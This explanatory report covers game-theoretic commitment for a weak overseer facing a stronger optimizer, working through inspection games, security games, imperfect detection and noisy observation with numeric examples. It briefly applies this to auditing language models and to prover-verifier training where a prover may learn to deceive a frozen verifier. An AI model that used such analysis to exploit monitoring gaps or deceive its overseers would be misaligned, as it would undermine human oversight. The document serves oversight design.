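# Who should move first when a weak overseer faces a strong optimizer

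## What it means for an overseer to move first

In game theory, commitment means fixing one's conduct before another party chooses, so that the other party must take it as given. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 in a model of two firms deciding how much to produce. Both firms choose at once in an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, but in Stackelberg's, one firm sets its quantity first and the other responds. The first firm can profit considerably from this order. Games with a leader and a follower are now called Stackelberg games.

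Inspection is one of the fields where the idea took hold. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how an arms-control inspector should spread a few inspections over many occasions. In 1966, Michael Maschler asked what changes if the inspector can announce a plan and must keep to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to study a language model that produces answers and a second model that decides which answers to audit.

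The two parties have many names in this literature, such as inspector and inspectee, defender and attacker, principal and agent, or verifier and prover. This report calls the party that inspects, judges or approves the overseer, and the party whose conduct is in question the optimizer. The optimizer is the more capable of the two and chooses whatever conduct best serves its goal, given what it knows of the overseer's plans. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require a mind. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, use a model's "incentive" toward a behaviour to mean only that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable.

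### Ways of being weak

The most obvious way an overseer can be weak is that it can't inspect everything. The US Supplemental Security Income programme pays monthly cash only to applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. Verifying every claim is costly, so the agency can audit only a fraction of applicants. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses this problem to motivate its model. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar shortage at Los Angeles International Airport, which served 70 to 80 million passengers a year at the time but had too few police and bomb-sniffing dogs to watch every road and terminal.

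An overseer may also inspect and still miss a violation. In *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), the inspector's test sometimes raises a false alarm and sometimes misses an illegal act. More inspections do not fully solve this, since each one has the same chance of error.

Not knowing the other side's goals hurts the first mover more than the second. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a defender must know what the attacker stands to gain and lose at each target to compute the best rule to commit to, whereas the attacker needs to know only the rule. If both sides choose at once, the attacker loses this advantage because it must predict what the defender will do from the defender's payoffs.

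An overseer can also end up moving first without deciding to, because it updates more slowly than the optimizer adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to craft emails that get past it, so the filter's operator in effect moves first. If the operator retrains every couple of hours while spammers adapt once a week, the roles reverse.

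The last kind of weakness is a lack of computing power. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up games in which a limited but trustworthy verifier must decide whether an answer is right, and a stronger, untrustworthy prover argues for one answer whether or not it is true. The verifier cannot reliably solve the problem alone, but it can gain from the prover's messages if it can check them.

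### Leaders, followers and equilibria

A pure strategy is a single definite action, such as "inspect". A mixed strategy assigns fixed probabilities to actions, such as "inspect with probability 0.1". A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given the other side's strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists use Nash equilibrium as the standard prediction for simultaneous play, which covers any case where neither side learns the other's choice before making its own.

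A Stackelberg equilibrium drops that symmetry. The leader works out the follower's best response to each strategy the leader could choose, then commits to the strategy that leaves the leader best off after that response. In symbols, the leader chooses x to maximize u(x, BR(x)), where u is the leader's payoff and BR(x) is the follower's best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the leader to an outer loop in machine learning, which changes slowly, and the follower to an inner loop, which adapts to whatever the outer loop has set.

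When the follower has several best responses, the "strong" version of the equilibrium assumes that it picks the one the leader prefers. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the leader can usually make the follower strictly prefer that response by shifting its own strategy slightly, so the assumption is needed mainly to make the optimum well defined.

All of this applies only if the leader has no way to backtrack on its commitment and the follower must see that commitment before choosing (Conitzer 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). The value of commitment is what the leader gains or loses compared with simultaneous play.

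### An inspection game, solved three ways

A small game with made-up payoffs illustrates the value of commitment. The overseer chooses whether to inspect, and the optimizer chooses whether to comply with a rule. The first number in each cell is the overseer's payoff and the second is the optimizer's.

| | Optimizer complies | Optimizer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
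| Overseer does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

The overseer loses 1 when it inspects a compliant optimizer, 10 when a violation goes undetected, and 6 when it catches one, so even a caught violation is much worse for it than compliance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calls this a standard assumption in such models, because a caught violation means that the inspection regime has failed to prevent one. The optimizer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a caught one.

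Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time. No pair of definite actions is stable. If the optimizer complies, the overseer does better not to inspect, and if the overseer does not inspect, the optimizer does better to violate. If the optimizer violates, the overseer does better to inspect, and if the overseer inspects, the optimizer does better to comply. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose their actions at random.

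To find it, let p be the probability of inspection. Violating gives the optimizer −9p + 1(1 − p), or 1 − 10p, and complying gives it 0. The optimizer is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so p = 0.1. Now let q be the probability of violation. Inspecting gives the overseer −1(1 − q) − 6q, or −1 − 5q, and not inspecting gives it −10q. These are equal at q = 0.2. The overseer's payoff is then −10 × 0.2 = −2, and the optimizer's is 0. Uncaught violations account for 1.8 of the overseer's loss of 2.

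Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so a larger penalty for the optimizer doesn't reduce violations. If the optimizer's loss from a caught violation rises from 9 to 19, the violation rate stays at 0.2, the inspection rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the overseer still ends up with −2. Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern between their two models, where stronger penalties deter bad answers but also weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. Their formulas for the mixed equilibrium give the original rates of 0.1 and 0.2 when the table's payoff differences are put in.

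Next, suppose the overseer commits to a definite action. If it commits to never inspecting, the optimizer violates and the overseer gets −10. If it commits to always inspecting, the optimizer complies and the overseer gets −1. Constant inspection is therefore the best pure commitment. It takes a great deal of effort but still gives the overseer more than the −2 it gets in simultaneous play.

The third possibility is to commit to a probability of inspecting. At an inspection rate of 0.11, the optimizer's expected payoff from a violation is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so it complies. The overseer then loses only what it spends on inspections, and its payoff is −0.11. As the rate falls toward 0.1, the overseer's payoff rises toward −0.1. At exactly 0.1 the optimizer is indifferent, and in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium it complies. Just below 0.1, the optimizer gains from violating and does so every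 time. At a rate of 0.09, for example, the overseer's payoff drops to −9.64.

The overseer inspects about as often as it did in simultaneous play, yet its loss shrinks from 2 to about 0.1. The whole gain comes from the change in the optimizer's behavior. In simultaneous play, an overseer that was certain of compliance would stop inspecting, so some violations have to occur for inspection to be worthwhile. A committed overseer has bound itself to inspect, so it keeps inspecting even if no violations occur. The improvement does not come at the optimizer's expense, since the optimizer's payoff is 0 in the simultaneous game and at most a vanishing amount away from 0 under either commitment. Von Stengel proves that the follower's payoff stays the same in every two-by-two game with this structure of preferences. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*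 that, in the standard model, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least its simultaneous-play payoff.

An announcement alone would not achieve this. Once the optimizer complies, inspections only lower the overseer's payoff, and the overseer could raise it from −0.1 to 0 by quietly skipping them all. An optimizer that foresees this will violate, so the overseer's promise to inspect deters violations only if the overseer cannot go back on it.

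### Committing to a rule and committing to an action

A committed overseer reveals its inspection rate but not which days it will inspect. On any given day, an optimizer that knows the rate is 0.11 still faces an 11 per cent chance of losing 9, and that chance makes it comply.

This differs from tossing the coin first and then announcing the result. Suppose the overseer draws lots every Sunday, giving each day of the coming week a 0.1 chance of inspection, and publishes the list of inspection days. The long-run inspection rate is the same as before, but the optimizer now complies on the listed days and violates on all the others, so the overseer's average payoff is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.1. An optimizer that could predict the draw would do just as much damage without the list.

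Conitzer makes the general point with another small game. The leader gets 1 if both sides choose at the same time, and 2 if it can commit to its best single action. If it can commit to playing two actions with nearly equal probabilities, it gets almost 2.5. It could never get more than 2 by randomly picking a single action to commit to, because the follower would see which action was drawn before responding. The leader therefore has to make the probabilities public but keep each outcome secret until the moment of action. Von Stengel describes a device for this, a "roulette wheel" whose probability the other side can verify. On each occasion, the wheel determines whether an inspection takes place at the same time as the optimizer makes its choice.

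Fixed probabilities are the simplest kind of decision rule. More generally, a decision rule is a plan for every case that may arise, and it can depend on what the overseer learns along the way. Das and colleagues compare an agency that commits to a fixed audit probability for each category of claim with one that commits to a formula for setting audit probabilities based on the claims it receives. Both agencies move first, because applicants know the agency's plan before they file, even though the second agency's audit rates depend on what they file. Under the paper's assumptions, the more flexible plan gives no advantage. The opposite of commitment is discretion, where the overseer decides case by case and nothing fixes in advance how it will decide.

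An overseer with limited inspections needs a plan of this kind, because the right inspection rate today depends on how many inspections are left. In von Stengel's model, the overseer has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the optimizer can count them. In an example with two days and one inspection, the optimizer intends at most one violation. The optimizer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a caught one. The overseer loses 1 from an undetected violation and one half from a caught one. If the overseer uses its inspection on the first day, the optimizer can safely violate on the second. If it saves the inspection, it can inspect on the second day for certain, and the optimizer will comply that day.

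Under von Stengel's formulas, the overseer inspects on the first day with probability one third, with or without commitment. Commitment halves the overseer's expected loss, from two thirds to one third. With commitment, the optimizer complies while the inspection is unused, and violates only on the second day if the overseer inspected on the first, which happens one time in three. Commitment cannot remove this remaining loss because nothing deters the optimizer once the last inspection is used.

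### The question and the kinds of evidence

These examples assume conditions that favor commitment. The optimizer sees the rule, believes it, cannot predict the draw and responds without error. The overseer knows the optimizer's payoffs well enough to set the threshold at 0.1, and it can bind itself to the rule. Real overseers often don't meet all of these conditions, and some may do better to keep their discretion and react to what the optimizer does. The question is therefore when committing first helps a weak overseer and when it hurts.

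Theorems on leader-follower games give an exact answer for a stated model and can show which assumption a result depends on, but not whether that assumption holds at an airport or a benefits office. Laboratory games test the behavioural assumptions by having people respond to a commitment for real money under controlled conditions. Taylor and colleagues caution that the volunteers come from a different population than actual attackers, and *Security Applications* (2009) adds that laboratory tasks leave out parts of the real problem.

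Field experiments on inspection and policing show how people behave when the penalties are real, though the researcher seldom knows exactly what they believe about the overseer's rule. Deployed security systems show whether an organisation can produce and follow a randomized schedule every day, and what its checkpoints find. They provide little evidence about deterrence, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible to measure directly because that would require counting attacks that never happened. In training experiments, such as those of Anil and colleagues, the researcher can set both the order of moves and the gap in ability between verifier and prover. The researcher can then freeze the verifier and keep training the prover to see whether the prover learns to deceive it.

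## Why committing to a random rule cannot hurt in the standard model

In the inspection game, committing to an inspection rate cut the overseer's loss from 2 to about 0.1. The size of that gain depends on the payoffs, but von Stengel and Zamir proved that in every game with two players and finitely many actions, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy gets at least its simultaneous-play payoff.

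### The leader's fallback

The proof starts from any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose the leader commits to the mixed strategy it uses there. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, and so is each action it mixes over. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average of its payoffs against those actions, so one of them must give the leader at least that much. If the follower picks that action, the leader loses nothing by going first. Another commitment may give the leader a higher payoff.

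In the inspection game, the overseer's payoff of −2 under simultaneous play is a weighted average of −0.1, when the optimizer complies, and −9.6, when it violates. An overseer that commits to its random rule always gets the better payoff, −0.1.

The same reasoning gives a strict gain in many other games. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) assume that the game is nondegenerate, meaning that a mixed strategy over k actions never has more than k single actions as best responses. They show that if both sides use all of their actions in an equilibrium, commitment gives the leader strictly more than that equilibrium does, unless the leader's equilibrium strategy already maximizes its worst-case payoff. They also prove that if the best commitment in such a game is a definite action, that action and the follower's response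 form a Nash equilibrium. A leader whose best commitment gives it more than every Nash equilibrium must therefore be randomizing. A definite action can still improve on simultaneous play, as constant inspection did, but some mixed commitment will then do better.

Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer explains why a mediator cannot do more for the leader than commitment does. If the leader takes over the mediator's job and commits to the joint distribution, it must still make obedience worthwhile for the follower, but its own obedience is no longer a constraint. It therefore gets at least what the best correlated equilibrium would give it. Each recommendation to the follower goes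 with some mixed strategy for the leader, and the leader's payoff is an average over the recommendations. The leader can therefore pick the recommendation with the highest payoff for itself and commit to the mixed strategy that goes with it. The follower would choose the recommended action anyway, so the leader needs no message.

The guarantee applies to games with one leader and one follower. With several followers, a commitment also changes the game the followers play among themselves, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold.

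### Ties that the leader cannot break

The fallback argument depends on an indifferent follower choosing the action the leader prefers. In a generic game, the leader can ensure this by shifting its strategy slightly, as it did by inspecting at a rate just above 0.1.

In a nongeneric game, some ties survive every such adjustment. Suppose the optimizer in the inspection game can comply on time or late, and is indifferent between the two whatever the overseer does. Late compliance lowers the overseer's payoff by a further 3. No inspection rate makes the optimizer prefer to comply on time, so a committed overseer may get anything from −3.1 to −0.1. In simultaneous play, the inspection rate is still 0.1 and the violation rate still 0.2, and the overseer gets between −4.4 and −2, depending on how often the optimizer is late. A tie can also persist because the response the leader wants is never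 strictly best for the follower and only ties for best at certain commitments.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the leader's possible payoffs in such games form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games. The bottom of the interval is at least as high as the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the top is at least as high as the leader's highest Nash payoff. Because the guarantee only compares the ends of the two ranges, a particular payoff from leading can still be lower than a particular Nash payoff. For example, an overseer that leads gets −3.1 if the optimizer complies late, which is worse than the −2 it would get in simultaneous play if the optimizer complied punctually. But if the optimizer's habits are the same in both cases, leading is better. Against an optimizer that always complies late, the overseer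 gets −3.1 by leading and −4.4 in simultaneous play.

### Zero-sum games

Commitment gains nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The follower's best response to a mixed strategy x is then also the response that hurts the leader most. A player who goes first can therefore secure

max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where u is that player's payoff and y is the other side's strategy. If the other side has to commit first, the same player gets

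min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal when both sides can use mixed strategies, a result known as the minimax theorem. Leonardos and Melolidakis recount that he and Oskar Morgenstern later introduced the idea through two auxiliary games, one for each order of moves.

The theorem depends on the leader being able to randomize, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the leader commits to rock, the follower always plays paper and the leader gets −1. If the leader commits to playing each action a third of the time, knowing this doesn't help the follower, and the leader averages 0, the same as in simultaneous play. An uneven mixture gives a result in between. For example, if the leader plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, the follower's best response is paper, which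 wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the leader averages −0.25.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) note in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that pure commitment may leave the leader above or below its Nash payoff, whereas the best mixed commitment always gives the leader at least the payoff of its best Nash equilibrium.

Leonardos and Melolidakis show that players also gain nothing by committing in a wider class of antagonistic games. In these games, a player who improves its own payoff by changing only its own strategy never improves the other side's. The inspection game falls outside this class because, when the overseer inspects, an optimizer that switches from violation to compliance raises its own payoff by 9 and the overseer's by 5. Both sides would rather avoid a caught violation, and a committed overseer can use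 that shared interest.

### A bad action that becomes useful

Commitment can make it worthwhile for a player to use an action they would otherwise never choose. Korzhyk and colleagues and Conitzer both illustrate this with the following game, which produces the payoffs of 1, 2 and almost 2.5 mentioned earlier. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
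|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Action a gives the leader 1 more than action b whatever the follower does, so a strictly dominates b. In simultaneous play the leader therefore chooses a, the follower responds with c, and each gets 1.

If the leader commits to playing b with probability q, the follower gets 1 − q from c and q from d, so it switches to d once q reaches one half. The leader then gets 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, which is 2.5 at q = 0.5. Playing the worse action half the time lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5, but moving the follower from c to d raises it by 2. Part of this gain comes from the follower, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

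The game also illustrates Leonardos and Melolidakis's result that giving the leader more actions never lowers what it can get by commitment, but can lower its Nash payoff. A leader who had only action b would get 2, because the follower would play d. Adding action a lowers the leader's payoff in simultaneous play to 1 and raises its payoff under commitment to 2.5.

### Security games

Many overseers have to decide where to look as well as whether to look. A security game models this as a contest between a defender (the overseer) and an attacker (the optimizer). The attacker chooses one of n targets. The defender has K resources, such as guards, and assigns each to a schedule, which is a set of targets that one resource can cover together. Each side has one payoff for a target if it is covered and another if it is not. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker there,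 but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

A mixed strategy for the defender produces a coverage probability cᵢ for each target i. If the attacker strikes target i, the defender's expected payoff is

cᵢ × (its payoff if covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (its payoff if uncovered),

and the attacker's has the same form.

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. An attack on A when it is uncovered gives the attacker 3 and the defender −8. An attack on B when it is uncovered gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2. An attack on a covered target gives both 0. If the guard is at A with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B.

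| Chance of guarding A | Attacker's payoff at A | Attacker's payoff at B | Target it strikes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | A | −8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A | −4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | B, by tie-breaking | −1.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | B | −1.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | −2 |

The defender does best by committing to guard A three quarters of the time. If it splits its time evenly between A and B, A remains the more attractive target and the defender loses 4. Always guarding A is better than an even split, but then an attack on B is certain to succeed.

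In simultaneous play, the defender randomizes only if guarding A and guarding B save it the same amount. If the attacker strikes A with probability r, guarding A saves 8r and guarding B saves 2(1 − r), which are equal at r = 0.2. The attacker must also be indifferent between the targets, so the guard is again at A three quarters of the time. The defender's expected payoff is −2 when the attacker strikes A and −1.5 when it strikes B, for a weighted average of −1.6. Commitment improves this only to −1.5, and the attacker gets 0.75 with or without it.

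The coverage is the same in both cases, and Korzhyk and colleagues proved a more general result. If the attacker strikes one target and any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The second condition means that a guard who can cover two targets may also cover just one. If each resource can cover any single target, the best coverage is also unique, apart from certain coincidences in the payoffs.

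The first of the proof's two steps shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. In the example, that minimum is 0.75. The defender's losses affect how often the attacker strikes each target but not how the defender spreads its coverage. If the loss at A were 80 instead of 8, the guard would still be at A three quarters of the time.

Second, suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then increase coverage of all the targets the attacker likes best, trimming the increases where necessary to keep those targets slightly more attractive than the others. The attacker would still strike one of them, but the defender would now cover it better, so the original strategy was not the best commitment. Trimming requires removing coverage from one target without changing the rest, which is why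 subsets of schedules must be available.

By the theorem, a defender who satisfies these conditions does not need to know whether the attacker has watched its patrols, because the same coverage is an equilibrium choice in both cases. Airport checkpoints that each cover a single road fit the assumption. Air marshals fit it less well, because they fly complete tours and cannot easily cover one leg without the other.

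Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the result fails because schedules are inflexible. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker never wants to strike 3 or 4. The defender gets 9 or 10 from an attack on target 1, depending on coverage, but −3 or −2 from an attack on target 2. In simultaneous play, the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. A committed defender assigns the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time. This makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender gets 9.5 on average.

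### Attacks on several targets

The equivalence can also fail when the attacker strikes more than one target, even if each guard covers just one. One of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples has three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. If target 1 is attacked while uncovered, the defender loses 11 and the attacker gains 3. If it is covered, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. If target 2 or 3 is attacked while uncovered, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2. If it is covered, the defender loses nothing and the attacker gains nothing.

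A committed defender wants to steer both attacks away from target 1. It guards target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time, which makes all three equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker again breaks the tie in the defender's favour by striking targets 2 and 3, and the defender's expected payoff is −5.

In simultaneous play, guarding target 1 does not affect where the attacker strikes. A guard there saves only 1, so the defender does better to guard targets 2 and 3 half the time each. The attacker always strikes target 1 and one of the other two, and the defender gets −12.5. Commitment improves the defender's payoff by 7.5, far more than in the two-target game, but only if the attacker observes the coverage. If the attacker instead plays as in the simultaneous game, the committed coverage gives the defender about −12.8, slightly less than its Nash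 strategy would.

To see how often such conflicts arise, Korzhyk and colleagues varied the number of guards, the number of attacks, and the size and number of schedules, and generated 1,000 random games for each combination. Each game had ten targets, with payoffs drawn from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. For each game they computed a Stackelberg strategy and checked whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

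With one attack and schedules that each cover one target, the Stackelberg strategy always passed the test, as the theorem requires. With one attack and schedules that each cover two or three targets, it failed in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three attacks, failures were much more common across a wide range of settings. These games used random payoffs, and a real defender may more often face payoffs that make the strategy fail, for example at a site where an attack would be catastrophic whether or not a guard was present.

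### When inspections miss violations

The inspection game has so far assumed that every inspection catches any violation. Suppose instead that an inspection catches a violation with probability d and never accuses a compliant optimizer. If the overseer inspects at rate p, it detects a violation with probability pd, and the optimizer's expected payoff from violating is 1 − 10pd. The optimizer complies only if pd is at least 0.1. At d = 0.5, the overseer has to inspect at a rate of at least 0.2, and at d = 0.1 it has to inspect every time. If d is below 0.1, the optimizer expects to gain from violating even under constant inspection, so no inspection rule deters it.

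Poor detection hurts the overseer even more in simultaneous play. If each inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, a violation that it inspects but fails to detect leaves it with −11. An overseer that is certain of a violation gets −11 + 5d by inspecting and −10 by not inspecting, so inspection is worthwhile only if d is above 0.2.

| Chance that an inspection catches a violation | Inspection rate needed to deter | Overseer's payoff with commitment | Overseer's payoff in simultaneous play |
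|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −8 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.05 | none is enough | −10 | −10 |

Commitment helps an overseer most when its test is poor but still useful. When d is between 0.1 and 0.2, an uncommitted overseer never inspects, because inspecting isn't worthwhile even when a violation is certain, so the optimizer always violates. A committed overseer inspects often enough that the optimizer always complies. When d is below 0.1, commitment has no value.

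A larger penalty lowers this threshold. If the optimizer gains g from an undetected violation and loses L from a caught one, pd must be at least g/(g + L) to deter violations. With g = 1, raising L from 9 to 99 lowers the required chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.01, so a test with d = 0.05 deters violations at an inspection rate of 0.2. In the earlier example of simultaneous play, by contrast, a larger penalty left the violation rate unchanged.

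Repeating a weak test can also help, provided its errors are independent. Three independent checks that each catch a violation 5 per cent of the time will together catch it about 14 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter violations if the overseer runs the checks often. If all three miss the same kind of violation, the repetition adds nothing. This seriously limits repetition against a capable optimizer, which can choose the kind of violation it commits. If the test catches one kind half the time and another, equally profitable kind only 5 per cent of the time, the optimizer will choose the second, so the overseer has to set its inspection rate by the lower figure.

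### The cost of finding the best commitment

An overseer with little computing power has to find its best rule before it can commit to it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that this takes only polynomial time in a two-player game written out as a table, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. For each of the follower's actions, their method finds the highest payoff the leader can get while keeping that action a best response. Each of these steps is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The leader then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff.

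The inspection game requires two such programs. To induce compliance, the overseer maximizes −p subject to 1 − 10p ≤ 0, which gives p = 0.1 and a payoff of −0.1. To induce a violation, it maximizes −10 + 4p subject to 1 − 10p ≥ 0, which again gives p = 0.1 but a payoff of −9.6, so the overseer chooses to induce compliance.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is harder than solving the leader's problem. Conitzer notes that it is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. The best-known algorithm, by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, takes exponential time on some games. The leader's problem is easier because each linear program fixes the follower's action and solves only for the leader's probabilities.

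The table itself can be too large to write down. A defender with ten guards and 100 targets has about 17 trillion ways to place them. If each guard can cover any single target, the defender can instead choose 100 coverage probabilities, one per target, that add up to at most ten. More complicated schedules do not always allow this shortcut. Conitzer and Sandholm also found that the problem becomes NP-hard when the leader faces several possible types of follower with different payoffs, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP.

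Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the analysis to leaders who can promise payments as well as commit to a mixed strategy. In their opening example, the leader gets 0 in the only Nash equilibrium. It can do no better by committing to a mixed strategy or promising payments alone, but it can get one third by doing both. With one follower of known type, the best combination still takes polynomial time to compute. With two followers who respond to each other, the problem is NP-hard even if the leader has just one action and decides only what to pay.

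## When the rule is poorly seen, not believed or predictable

An optimizer can respond to an inspection rate only if it knows the rate. The usual reason for assuming that it does, given in Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that an attacker can watch a defender repeatedly and learn how often the defender takes each action before acting itself.

Counting inspections is a slow way to learn the inspection rate. At a rate of 0.11, an optimizer that watches for 100 days sees nine or fewer inspections about a third of the time. If it takes that count at face value, it violates, and the overseer's expected payoff falls from −0.11 to about −3.2. At a rate of 0.2, the optimizer makes this mistake about twice in a thousand, and the overseer gets about −0.22. An overseer whose rate is known only from its record therefore needs a wider margin above the threshold than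 one whose rate is public.

### Noise in the follower's view

Even a nearly perfect view of the leader's choice can cause trouble, as Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed with a game between two firms. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through the example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
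|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both sides move at the same time, C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so both sides play C and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader plays S, the follower responds with S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice only through a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time. The leader can no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would expect S, treat any signal of C as an error, and play S regardless, so the leader could switch to C and get 6. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from simultaneous play, where the leader plays C and the follower ignores the signal.

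The same argument works for any amount of noise, as long as every action can produce every signal. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, note that the pure equilibria of the noisy game and the simultaneous game are guaranteed to be the same only if the follower always has a single best response.

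van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They proved that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A signal of C is then as likely to be true as false, because the leader rarely plays C and the signal is rarely wrong. The follower is indifferent after such a signal and plays C about half the time, which is just enough to deter the leader from playing C more often. The leader's payoff is 4.99.

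The leader's payoff in this equilibrium falls gradually as the noise grows, to about 4.88 when the signal is wrong one time in ten and 4.5 when it is wrong one time in four. Turocy found that the equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S and gets little more than 4, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether a leader keeps its advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a way to choose among equilibria, which selects the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Experienced players in Huck and Müller's laboratory test also came close to that outcome. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that small noise preserves at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation, but only for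 generic payoffs.

### Noisy reports about an overseer

The inspection game is less fragile than Bagwell's example because it has no pure equilibrium for the players to revert to. Suppose the overseer announces an inspection rate of 0.2 and then privately either inspects at that rate or stops inspecting. Before choosing, the optimizer receives a report on which of these the overseer is doing, and the report is wrong with probability e.

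If the overseer always followed the rule, the optimizer would dismiss bad reports as errors, and the overseer could stop inspecting without consequence. In equilibrium the overseer therefore sometimes lapses. If it lapses with probability e, which is also the reports' error rate, a bad report is true half the time. The expected inspection rate after a bad report is then 0.1, which leaves the optimizer indifferent between violating and complying. Let v be the probability that the optimizer violates after a bad report. The overseer's payoff is −0.2 − 9ev if it follows the rule and −10(1 − e)v if it lapses. These are equal when v = 0.2/(10 − 19e).

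| Chance that the report is wrong | Chance that the overseer lapses | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

This is the game's only equilibrium whenever the noisy report is right more than half the time. If the report is wrong one time in four, the overseer still gets most of the benefit of commitment. The overseer falls back to the −2 of simultaneous play only when the report is right just half the time, which makes it worthless.

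### Followers who must pay to look

The follower can sometimes see the leader's choice perfectly, but only at a cost. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found that in two-player games with finitely many actions, a small cost has much the same effect as small noise. If the leader plays a pure strategy in equilibrium, the follower already knows what it will see and has no reason to pay to look. The leader then has no reason to depart from what it would choose if both moved simultaneously. If the cost is low enough, mixed equilibria restore the value of commitment.

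The inspection game again illustrates the mixed case. Suppose the optimizer can give up 0.05 to learn whether the overseer is following its announced rate of 0.2. In equilibrium, the overseer lapses 5 per cent of the time. The optimizer gains 1 from a violation when it finds a lapse, so its expected gain from looking is 0.05, which equals the observation cost. It looks 2 per cent of the time and otherwise complies. The overseer therefore loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 on average when it lapses, the same as when it follows the rule. Its payoff is −0.2, so the observation cost does not leave it worse off.

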